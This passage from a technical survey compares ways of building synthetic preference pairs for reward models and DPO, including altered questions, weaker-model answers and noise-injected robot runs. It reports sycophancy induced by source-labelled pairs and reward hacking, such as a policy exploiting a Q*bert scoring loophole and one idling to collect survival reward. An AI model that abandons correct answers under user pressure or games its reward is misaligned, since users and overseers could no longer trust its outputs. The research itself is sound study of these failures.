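The alternative is to have a model answer a different question. In the train example, the developer changes the arrival time from 16:45 to 17:45 and asks for the length of the trip. A competent model replies "3 hours 35 minutes", perhaps with flawless working. The developer then pairs this reply with the original question, for which it is wrong. The model has no reason to refuse or exaggerate, because it is never asked to do badly.

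Such an answer is wrong because it does not fit the question. Its subtraction is correct, so the pair teaches a reward model to check an answer against the prompt but teaches it little about arithmetic. A competent policy will rarely answer an entirely different question, but it may overlook one condition in a long request. Changing a single condition imitates this mistake best.

A reward model learns little from ordinary preference pairs about whether an answer fits its question, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question and seldom differ in relevance. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, measured the consequence with a test called Contrast Instructions. They searched four datasets for similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. A reward model should score "Random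 Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" when the question is about RAM. Reward models with 7 billion parameters, trained on ordinary pairs from the same datasets, chose the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people.

In a second version of the test, the answer stays the same and the question changes. The reward models were right 49.4% of the time and people 81.7%. The models' low accuracy is less surprising here, because ordinary pairs do not determine how scores compare across two prompts. The first version compares two answers to one prompt, so that explanation does not apply to it.

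Shen, Chen and colleagues then trained a reward model on examples of this kind from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Human raters compared this policy's answers to 500 questions with those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. They preferred the new policy's answers for 42% of the questions and the other policy's for 31%, and were unsure about the rest. They rated the new answers as more useful, but hardly more factual or relevant. Training on such examples barely changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, so a standard test would not have shown the improvement. Robotics researchers use a similar method, keeping a video and changing the instruction that goes with it.

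Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge entirely on altered questions, without human preference labels:

1. A language model answers a question as usual. This is the preferred answer.
2. The model sees the question and the answer, writes a related but different question, and answers that one well. This is the rejected answer.
3. The judge compares the two answers 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. One judgment that agrees with the label goes into the training data. If none agrees, the developer discards the pair.
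4. The developer trains the judge on these judgments and repeats the process from step 3 with the improved judge.

Five rounds of training raised the RewardBench score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also compared two ways of producing rejected answers. Altering the question gave a score of 83.8 and asking directly for a bad answer gave 80.7, so both improved the judge.

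However, RewardBench favours judges trained with altered questions. Its score is the average of four categories. In one of them, the hard chat questions on which NVIDIA compared its judges, 419 of the 456 pairs come from LLMBar, and in 226 of these the worse answer responds to a different question. A lead of about 12 points in this category alone would account for the difference between the overall scores of 83.8 and 80.7. On MT-Bench, where people compared ordinary chatbot answers, five rounds of training raised the judge's agreement with people's choices only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

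### Bad answers from the stronger model

In many preference datasets, the preferred answers come from a stronger model than the rejected ones, so a reward model can learn to favour the stronger model's style, such as longer answers with more specific details. Park and colleagues reverse this pairing. GPT-4 alters the question and answers the altered version, while a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 answers the original. GPT-4's answer is used as the rejected one because it is off topic, even though it is more polished.

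They adapted the method from Zeng and colleagues, who used it to make LLMBar difficult for AI judges. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write some of the altered questions and found others by searching a dataset for closely related questions. GPT-4's alterations were less varied, because it often replaced only a phrase with a related one.

Park and colleagues built 8,504 pairs, 3,062 with altered questions and 5,442 with requested errors. Adding them to a reward model's training data raised its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 65.1% to 80.7%, but lowered its accuracy on the easy ones from 99.4% to 97.2%. On a small test of particular biases, the reward model's score rose from 7 to 14 out of 17 when the wrong answer was longer, but fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 when the wrong answer contained more familiar knowledge, such as a common idiom.

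The requested errors helped on all three test collections, but the altered questions helped mainly on LLMBar. Without the pairs made with altered questions, the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while its accuracy on the other two collections changed by less than half a point. Park and colleagues attribute the fall to the similarity of these pairs to part of LLMBar.

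NVIDIA's researchers used the reversed arrangement in a recent, much larger system. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, DeepSeek-V3 altered the questions and wrote the preferred answers, and a newer version of the same model wrote the rejected ones. The researchers took the rejected answers from the stronger model because the pairs would otherwise be too easy. About 46,000 of the 82,000 training pairs came from two human-labelled datasets, and the remaining pairs, roughly 36,000, were constructed. The resulting 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 95.2 on RewardBench, but its size and the human data also contributed, so the score does not show how much the altered questions helped. Wang, Lee and colleagues also found that smaller reward models were influenced more by style than by overall quality, which suggests that they need such pairs more.

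The reversal can create its own shortcut. If the stronger model writes every rejected answer, a reward model can reach a low loss by penalising that model's style. Park and colleagues warn of this opposite bias and recommend using their pairs only alongside other preference data, in which the stronger model's style is more common among the preferred answers. Developers can also add pairs labelled as ties, so that the reward model learns not to favour an answer for its style alone.

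### When the old question and the new one share an answer

Suppose the altered question has the train leave at 15:10 and arrive at 17:45. Both times have changed, but the trip still takes 2 hours 35 minutes, so a reply that gives only the duration is a correct answer labeled as rejected.

The check in both *OffsetBias* and *Nemotron-Cascade* would probably miss this. Both papers use a language model to judge whether the original and altered questions mean the same thing, and discard the pair if they do. These two questions are about different trains, so the pair would pass. A safer check would test the rejected answer against the original question, as Park and colleagues did for their requested errors.

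The swapped answers in Contrast Instructions have the same weakness. Shen, Chen and colleagues kept a pair of questions only if its score on a standard measure of similarity was between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the questions would be close but not equivalent. Yet in one of their examples, the questions ask for paraphrases of two tweets about the same American football player being the first quarterback picked, and the paraphrase of one nearly fits the other. On a sample of 100 items, the majority vote of three annotators matched the intended answer only about five times in six. Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem in LLMBar by inspecting all 419 pairs themselves, which would hardly be practical for 36,000.

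Automatic filters can lower or raise the share of wrong labels. Park and colleagues discarded every pair for which two existing judges both agreed with the label, because it was too easy. Together with their other checks, this removed about 60% of the pairs. But if the rejected answer is actually good, a competent judge will tend to disagree with the label, and the filter will keep the pair as a supposedly hard example. If, for example, 5% of labels are wrong, and the filter removes 70% of the correctly labelled pairs but only 10% of the mislabelled ones, wrong labels will make up 0.045 / (0.285 + 0.045), or about 14%, of the remaining pairs.

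Wang, Kulikov and colleagues filter in the opposite direction, discarding a pair if none of the judge's 15 attempts matches the label. This should remove many wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that the judge always gets wrong, the ones it most needs to learn from. Some of these pairs can return in later rounds, when a better judge judges them correctly at least once.

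## Rejected answers taken from a weaker model

A developer can also have two models answer the original question as well as they can, and mark the weaker model's answer as rejected. The answer from the larger or more capable model is labeled as preferred in every pair, without anyone comparing the two answers. For the train question, a model with 3 billion parameters might answer 2 hours 35 minutes, and one with 1.5 billion might answer 2 hours 45 minutes. Neither model has to make mistakes on purpose, so the errors in the rejected answers are real. However, a capable policy may no longer make the same errors as a smaller model.

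### ALMoST, an early reward model trained on source labels

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model using the rule of thumb that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt writes better answers. They generated the answers with LLaMA models that had no training in following instructions, steering them with example conversations. The reward model was the first step in building a chatbot called ALMoST.

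1. They ranked five set-ups. A 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples came first, followed by the same model with five standard examples, a 13-billion model with three, a 7-billion model with three, and the 7-billion model with one.
2. Each set-up answered the same questions, 10,000 in all. In a pair of answers to one question, the answer from the higher-ranked set-up became the preferred one.
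3. A simple filter removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It kept a pair only if the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one, or at least not unusually short for that question.
4. A second reward model, trained on 20,000 preferences from Stack Exchange, scored both answers. The pair stayed only if this model agreed with the label.

Kim and colleagues needed the filters because, as they put it, their assumptions "are often wrong": a good set-up sometimes writes a bad answer. They tested the reward model on pairs from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply:

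| Training data | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 13,687 source-labelled pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| The same without the Stack Exchange filter | 63.3% |
| The same without the simple filter | 55.5% |
| 25,057 Stack Exchange pairs | 63.7% |
| 11,738 human-labelled pairs | 65.2% |
| 43,835 human-labelled pairs | 71.8% |
| None (always choose the longer reply) | 59.4% |

The source labels did about as well as a similar number of human labels, but only after filtering. Without the simple filter, which itself favours longer preferred answers, the reward model did worse than always choosing the longer reply. Using the Stack Exchange preferences alone came within 1.5 points of the full method.

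Kim and colleagues checked the rule of thumb by having GPT-4 compare several set-ups with another chatbot, 160 times each. With the same style of examples, larger models won more often. But the 7-billion-parameter model with the carefully written examples won 52 comparisons, while the 30-billion-parameter model with five standard examples won 39. Size is therefore a fair guide only if the two models get the same prompt and had similar training, so later researchers usually take both models from one family.

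All the later training experiments below train a policy directly, mostly with DPO, and none trains a separate reward model.

### Two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of section headings in bold. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 of them per answer before training:

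| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with three sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to three | 6.1 |

Imitation reduced the number of sections the model wrote towards three, whereas training on the pairs increased it far beyond anything in the data, until the model made nearly every word a heading. The loss depends only on how much higher three sections score than two, and no pair shows that 81 is too many. A model can therefore learn a lot from a small difference, but DPO can amplify a difference the developer did not intend just as strongly.

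To test general quality, Geng and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter one answer 50,000 prompts. They then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The direction of the labels therefore mattered, although all these differences are small.

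The main experiment used Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but used no judge. They took every preferred answer from Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after DPO on the original Tülu 3 data.

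The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, so it was about as good as the model it helped to train. Pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion models are a stricter test, because those models averaged only 45.8 and 34.3. Training on these pairs still raised the trained model's average to 59.3.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Training made the policy worse when the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred over those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the policy's own. This explanation concerns how DPO changes a policy, so a separate reward model might learn from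 the same pairs without harm.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for logistic regression. Each model is a list of d weights θ, and it puts an input x in class 1 if θ·x ≥ 0 and in class 0 otherwise. A perfect set of weights θ* exists, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. A model's accuracy then depends only on the angle between θ and θ*:

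accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

A student with 80% accuracy is 36° away from θ*. Suppose its two teachers have accuracies of 70% and 60%, which puts them at 54° and 72°. For every input, the stronger teacher's class is the preferred answer and the weaker teacher's class is the rejected one. The argument has four steps:

1. If the teachers choose the same class, the pair has no effect. If they differ, the update moves the student's weights along x, in the direction that favours the stronger teacher's choice.
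2. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to θ_strong − θ_weak, with both teachers scaled to length 1.
3. The part of this difference that points towards θ* has size cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate, however bad both teachers are.
4. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors and lies at right angles to θ*. It does harm if it lines up with the student's own errors, but in a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other.

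With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. Some labels can be wrong, because the errors cancel out as long as the stronger teacher is right more often.

The guaranteed improvement can be small. If the errors of both teachers and the student are unrelated, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training also has to stop in time, because the student's weights eventually line up with the difference between the teachers' weights, which has an accuracy of just 57%. The result is much better if the two teachers err in the same direction, because subtraction then cancels most of their errors. In the extreme case, prolonged training raises the student's accuracy to 85%. This is a reason to take both teachers from the same model family.

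The proof assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions. But two language models also differ in features such as answer length and formatting, and these differences point in the same direction across pairs, so they don't cancel out.

### Better on average, or better in this pair

A source label marks the weaker model's answer as rejected in every pair, although the evidence shows only that its answers are worse on average. Suppose the larger model solves 60% of problems like the train question, the smaller one solves 40%, and their successes are independent. Only the larger model is right in 36% of pairs, and only the smaller one is right in 16%. In the remaining 48%, both are right or both are wrong. When exactly one answer is correct, the label therefore prefers it in 36 out of 52 cases, or 69% of the time. If both models answer "2 hours 35 minutes", the label marks a correct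 answer as rejected, and the reward model can learn only about presentation from that pair.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports similar figures for real models. It compared final answers with known solutions for seven pairings of a larger and a smaller model from the same family. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of answer pairs had exactly one correct answer, and in most of the others both were wrong. Where one answer was correct, the source label was correct in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on tasks that required searching for information, but only about 66.5% on reasoning problems. Training on one family's pairs, from models with 7 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve a stronger model.

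For open-ended prompts, labels can usually be checked only against another model's opinion. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the source labels in Geng and colleagues' best dataset. Replacing the source labels with GPT-4o's changed nearly a fifth of them but lowered the average score after DPO only slightly, from 63.4 to 62.9.

This could mean that the source labels were good enough, or that the policy's benchmark scores are a poor measure of label quality. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, give some support to the second explanation. They collected one model's correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, then used DPO to train a slightly larger model on four kinds of pairs, in which the preferred and rejected solutions could each be correct or incorrect. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the larger model's mathematics accuracy the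 most, from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but all four kinds helped, even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones.

So DPO can improve a policy's mathematics even when the labels are wrong about the final answer. Lee and colleagues think the policy learns from the quality of the reasoning, and they may be right. But a reward model has to rank answers, and it would do that badly if it learned to put incorrect solutions above correct ones. A gain from DPO is therefore weak evidence that the same pairs suit a reward model.

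Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate the reasoning in answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model, and kept the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on 5,000 of these pairs worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs this way makes the label closer to a judgment about each pair, but it requires the kind of judge that source labels were meant to replace.

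### Olmo 3 combined source labels with a judge

The Allen Institute for AI used both methods at scale to build Olmo 3, its open model family. For the chat version, its researchers took preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. For a second set of pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. The first version of the judged pairs brought no improvement over older data. The researchers suspected that the models in the pool had become too good, so the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. They then included answers from weak models in every set of answers and rejected the worst one in each.

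| Preference data for DPO | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs, first version | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs with weak models and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| 32B preferred to 0.6B | 57.6 |
| 32B preferred to 0.6B, plus judged pairs | 60.4 |

Combining the two kinds of pairs worked best, and the developers concluded that models learn different things from each. But about two-thirds of the extra gain over source labels alone came from one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, so the advantage is less general than it appears from the averages. The final dataset had about 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 longer conversations.

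In both kinds of pairs, the preferred answer tended to be longer. It was longer by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the source-labelled pairs, and the imbalance was nearly as large in the judged pairs. Models trained on these pairs became wordy, so for ordinary chat and longer conversations the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the scores on some mathematics benchmarks, where long answers score better, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. After the later reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher than one that had started without the length filter.

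### What the best-fitting reward measures

Length is one sign of which model wrote an answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out what a perfect fit to source labels would look like. Let p_L(y) be the probability that the larger model writes answer y to a prompt, and p_S(y) the probability that the smaller one does. If one of the answers A and B comes from each model, the chance that A is the larger model's is

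p_L(A) p_S(B) / [p_L(A) p_S(B) + p_L(B) p_S(A)] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(y) = log(p_L(y) / p_S(y))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r as the score. The reward that best fits the source labels therefore measures how much more typical an answer is of the larger model than of the smaller one. Quality affects this reward only to the extent that the two models' answers differ in quality. The same algebra applies to separate reward models and to DPO.

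Suppose the larger model writes "2 hours 35 minutes" with probability 0.5 and "2h 35m" with probability 0.05, while the smaller model writes each with probability 0.2. The scores are log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and log(0.05/0.2) = −1.39. The best-fitting reward model therefore prefers the first answer to the second with a probability of 91%, although both are correct and differ only in abbreviation. A mistake that both models make equally often scores 0, which is higher than the score of the correct "2h 35m".

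A real reward model will not fit the labels perfectly, and which differences it learns depends partly on which are easiest to detect. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much a single feature of style can reveal. If the larger model shows the feature in a share p_L of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_S, and the models write independently, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

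½ + ½ |p_L − p_S|

For example, if the larger model puts its final answer in bold 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, the bold type predicts the label in 75% of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this figure. If the larger model uses more bold type than the smaller one in mathematics and less in programming, the feature may look uninformative when averaged over the whole dataset, but a reward model can still learn the opposite pattern for each subject.

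Curci and colleagues measured such differences in a preference dataset made for a small OLMo 2 model. In the original version, many models wrote the answers and a language model ranked them. The researchers had several fixed pairs of models answer the same prompts again:

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Preferred answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | The same pool | 55% |
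| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% |

The OLMo 2 pairs show almost no preference for length, but their preferred and rejected answers may differ in formatting. For two of the pairings, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features other than length, such as bold type and hash signs, in answers to school mathematics problems. It ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pairing and 100% for the other.

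DPO on the original data raised the small OLMo 2 model's average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, but DPO on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points. Six models from other families all improved with the original data, but with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three got worse and the other three gained little or nothing. The policies nevertheless separated preferred from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more accurately in the fixed pairs, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise the source.

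Curci and colleagues' results conflict with Geng and colleagues' findings, even for closely related models. Geng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it averaged 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on its original preference data. The two teams used different generating models, benchmarks and versions of the loss, and Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller or older policies. Nobody has yet established which of these differences matters. Curci and colleagues also did not retrain without the style cues, so the cues are a likely but unproven cause of the poor results.

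They tested one remedy without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, took the answers from two different tiers. A given model could then write a preferred answer for one prompt and a rejected answer for another, which makes its habits less informative about which answer is preferred. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one policy and from 0.82 to 2.00 for another. A third improved slightly, and a fourth did not. All four remained well below the results with judged data.

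### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

A source label can also pass on behaviour that does not appear in any of the answers. Blank and colleagues studied whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and replied with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

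Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy rate was 12% before DPO and 32% after it. Training on the source-labelled pairs alone raised it to 35%, while the judged pairs had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts and answers but made Qwen3-0.6B's answers the preferred ones, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6%.

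Almost nothing in the training data looked like the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. A language-model judge found that preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. A person who read the pairs would probably conclude that they discouraged sycophancy.

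To test whether the pair of models supplying the answers explained the rise in sycophancy, Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on answers from different pairs. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. This is consistent with the formula for the best-fitting reward, which is also a log ratio between the two models. Six other preference-training methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, whereas imitating the preferred answers had less than half the effect.

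The researchers identified the pairs most associated with sycophancy, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 of them did not lower the rate of sycophancy. A random selection of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a developer would do better to test both models for unwanted behaviour before using their answers than to filter the pairs afterwards.

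Blank and colleagues trained only policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured one kind of sycophancy. They did not test whether a separate reward model picks up the same signal. The formula is a reason to expect that it would, but the strength of the effect could differ, because Razin and colleagues found that DPO depends more on the exact words of an answer than a separate reward model does.

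### A human expert's answer over a model's

A related rule takes the preferred answer from a human expert and the rejected one from a language model. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of psychological counselling. The data cover 118 cases with six sessions each, and the counsellor's original reply is the preferred answer in each pair. To check the labels, three licensed practitioners each chose the better reply in 200 pairs. They picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs, and their majority vote went to it in 96%.

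This agreement is much higher than for most source labels, but Zhou and colleagues had prompted the models to include a subtle fault in the rejected replies. The faults came from a list of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients report, such as a therapist who judges them or does not listen. The practitioners therefore confirmed that replies with a deliberate fault are usually worse, but they did not compare experts with models prompted to help. Some cases also came from a synthetic dataset, so no human counsellor wrote the "expert" reply.

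If a developer used the rule with ordinary model answers, the best-fitting reward would measure how much more typical an answer is of the experts than of the model. Typing errors and an abrupt tone could raise the score, as could clinical skill. Zhou and colleagues removed replies whose length differed greatly from the counsellor's, but this addresses only differences in length. The rule also depends on the experts being better at the task than the model. Where the model gives better answers, most of the labels would be reversed.

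## Rejected answers made by damaging a good one

A developer who already has a good answer can make the rejected one by changing a number or dropping a condition in a copy of it, without using a second model. The two versions are identical apart from the damage, so they don't have the differences in style and length that tend to separate two models' answers. The label relies on the assumption that damage makes an answer worse, and that more damage makes it worse still. Shuffling an answer's steps and making a simulated robot fail rely on the same assumption, but they also have their own problems.

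### Adding random actions to a robot's behaviour

The clearest statement of the premise comes from robotics. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced a method called D-REX. It starts from a few recordings of a task, such as playing a video game, with no scores and no ranking:

1. Train a policy to imitate the recordings by predicting the demonstrator's action in each situation.
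2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each moment, the policy takes its own action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Record several runs at each level.
3. Pair runs from different noise levels, and mark the run with less noise as preferred.
4. Fit a reward model that scores every moment of a run. The run's score is the sum, and the two sums go into the Bradley–Terry loss.
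5. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy on this reward.

If a robot falls more often in the noisier runs and turns left equally often at every noise level, the reward model learns to penalise falling, but the runs give it no basis for rewarding or penalising left turns. The new policy can do better than the demonstrator because it does less of whatever noise makes more common.

Brown and colleagues support the premise with a calculation. Let β be the chance that the imitating policy picks the best action, and suppose that there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost always wrong. Then

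chance of a wrong action = 1 − β(1 − ε)

With β = 0.8, the policy makes a wrong move 20% of the time without noise, 60% of the time at ε = 0.5 and always at ε = 1. Over many moves, the number of wrong ones will be close to its expected value, so noisier runs almost certainly contain more of them.

But the calculation counts mistakes without measuring the harm they do, and it assumes that β is the same in every situation. The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse than an expert the noisy policy can be. This limit rises as noise increases, but that does not prove that performance falls. Better evidence comes from experiments in two robot simulations and seven Atari games, where the average score fell almost steadily as noise increased.

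For the simulated robots, the researchers used 20 noise levels with 5 runs each, starting from a policy that had imitated a single demonstration. For the Atari games, they used ten demonstrations and 5 noise levels with 20 runs each. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, which played much better than chance but left plenty of room for improvement. As a comparison for the games, the researchers also trained policies on a constant reward of 1 for every moment the game continued:

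| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, including by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. The scores are averages from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points.

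Policies trained on the constant reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so some of D-REX's gain in those games may come from staying alive longer. In Enduro and Seaquest, a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, and policies trained on the constant reward learned almost nothing useful. The D-REX reward must therefore have captured more than survival in those two games.

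D-REX failed badly in Pong. The demonstrations averaged 3.7 points and the policy imitating them averaged 8.6, but the policy trained on the D-REX reward averaged −9.5 and lost its worst game by 21 points. Even the constant reward did better, which shows that a reward model trained on damaged behavior can be worse than no reward model at all. Brown and colleagues do not explain the failure.

In the Atari experiments, the researchers covered the score and similar displays on the screen so that the reward model could not rely on them instead of judging the play. They also added four recordings of a player doing nothing and labelled them as worse than everything else. Without these recordings, the new policy sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive. Random actions rarely produce a long period of inactivity, so the reward model had not learned from the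 other rejected runs that inactivity was bad.

### Noise does not always do the same harm

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this can lead to with three runs. If the scores of the least and most noisy runs are fixed at r₁ and r₃, the loss is smallest when the middle run scores

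r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

The formula does not include the middle run's noise level. With r₁ = 10 and r₃ = 0, the middle run gets a 5 whether 50% or 1% of its actions were random. The theorem treats the three scores as free variables, while a real reward model has to add up scores for individual moments. It would probably give similar scores to a clean run and one with 1% noise, because the two look almost the same. But the loss contains no information about how much harm a given amount of noise does.

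Chen and colleagues measured that harm in five Atari games and five robot simulations. Performance typically followed an S-shaped curve, with a steep drop whose position depended on the task and the policy. Their method, SSRR, estimates this curve and uses it in place of preference pairs:

1. Learn a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations together.
2. Add random actions to the policy, as in D-REX, and score the noisy runs with the rough reward.
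3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these scores, which gives an expected score for each noise level.
4. Train the final reward model so that each run's total matches the curve at its noise level.

The rough reward is unreliable for noisy behaviour it has never encountered, so the researchers also added noise while learning it. The table shows how well the final rewards correlated with the true ones, where 1 is perfect:

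| Robot | Runs from an imitating policy: D-REX | The same runs: SSRR | Runs from the improved policy: D-REX | The same runs: SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

On the runs that D-REX normally uses, fitting the curve made hardly any difference. On Hopper, almost all of the improvement came from generating the noisy runs with a better policy. The curve made a large difference only on Ant, a four-legged robot, and only with the runs from the better policy. The quality of the answer before the damage can therefore matter as much as how a developer ranks the damage.

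The full method produced policies that scored 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. It also taught a real robot arm to return table tennis balls 32% faster than in the demonstrations, counting only successful strokes. The arm could not jump between random speeds, so the researchers had to use smooth disturbances that it could physically carry out.

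SSRR still gives every run with the same amount of noise the same target. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), by the same researchers, objects that the effect of noise depends on where it falls. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, random actions during that time do little harm, while the same number during a difficult manoeuvre can ruin the run. Two runs with 30% noise may therefore deserve very different scores.

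They also object that random actions cover only a few kinds of failure. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays in roughly the same place, but one that runs steadily backwards does worse. No amount of random noise reliably produces steady backward running, so a reward model trained on noisy runs has to extrapolate to score it.

This objection also limits a theoretical argument for D-REX. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining reward functions, so seven would rule out 99%. That requires comparisons that differ from each other randomly, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is not feasible in practice. D-REX compares more and less erratic behaviour, so its comparisons mostly test the same thing.

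The 2021 method, S3RR, replaces random actions with weaker learners. It trains several policies on the same task and gives some of them fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or a stronger penalty on large network weights. Policies with more severe restrictions should perform worse. The rest of the procedure follows SSRR. This is similar to taking rejected answers from a weaker language model, except that the developer weakens the model on purpose.

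| Source of the worse runs | HalfCheetah: correlation | HalfCheetah: policy score | Ant: correlation | Ant: policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.94 | 573 | 0.94 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.98 | 4,968 | 0.82 | 944 |
| Stronger weight penalty | 1.00 | 8,022 | 0.74 | 952 |
| Random actions (SSRR) | 0.94 | 2,853 | 0.97 | 3,944 |

The average demonstration scored 803 on HalfCheetah and 1,298 on Ant. Two of the three restrictions worked very well on HalfCheetah, but all three produced Ant policies that were worse than the average demonstration. The restriction to fewer demonstrations failed on both robots even though its rewards correlated at 0.94 with the true ones, so a reward that correlates highly with the true one on recorded runs can still be unsafe to optimise.

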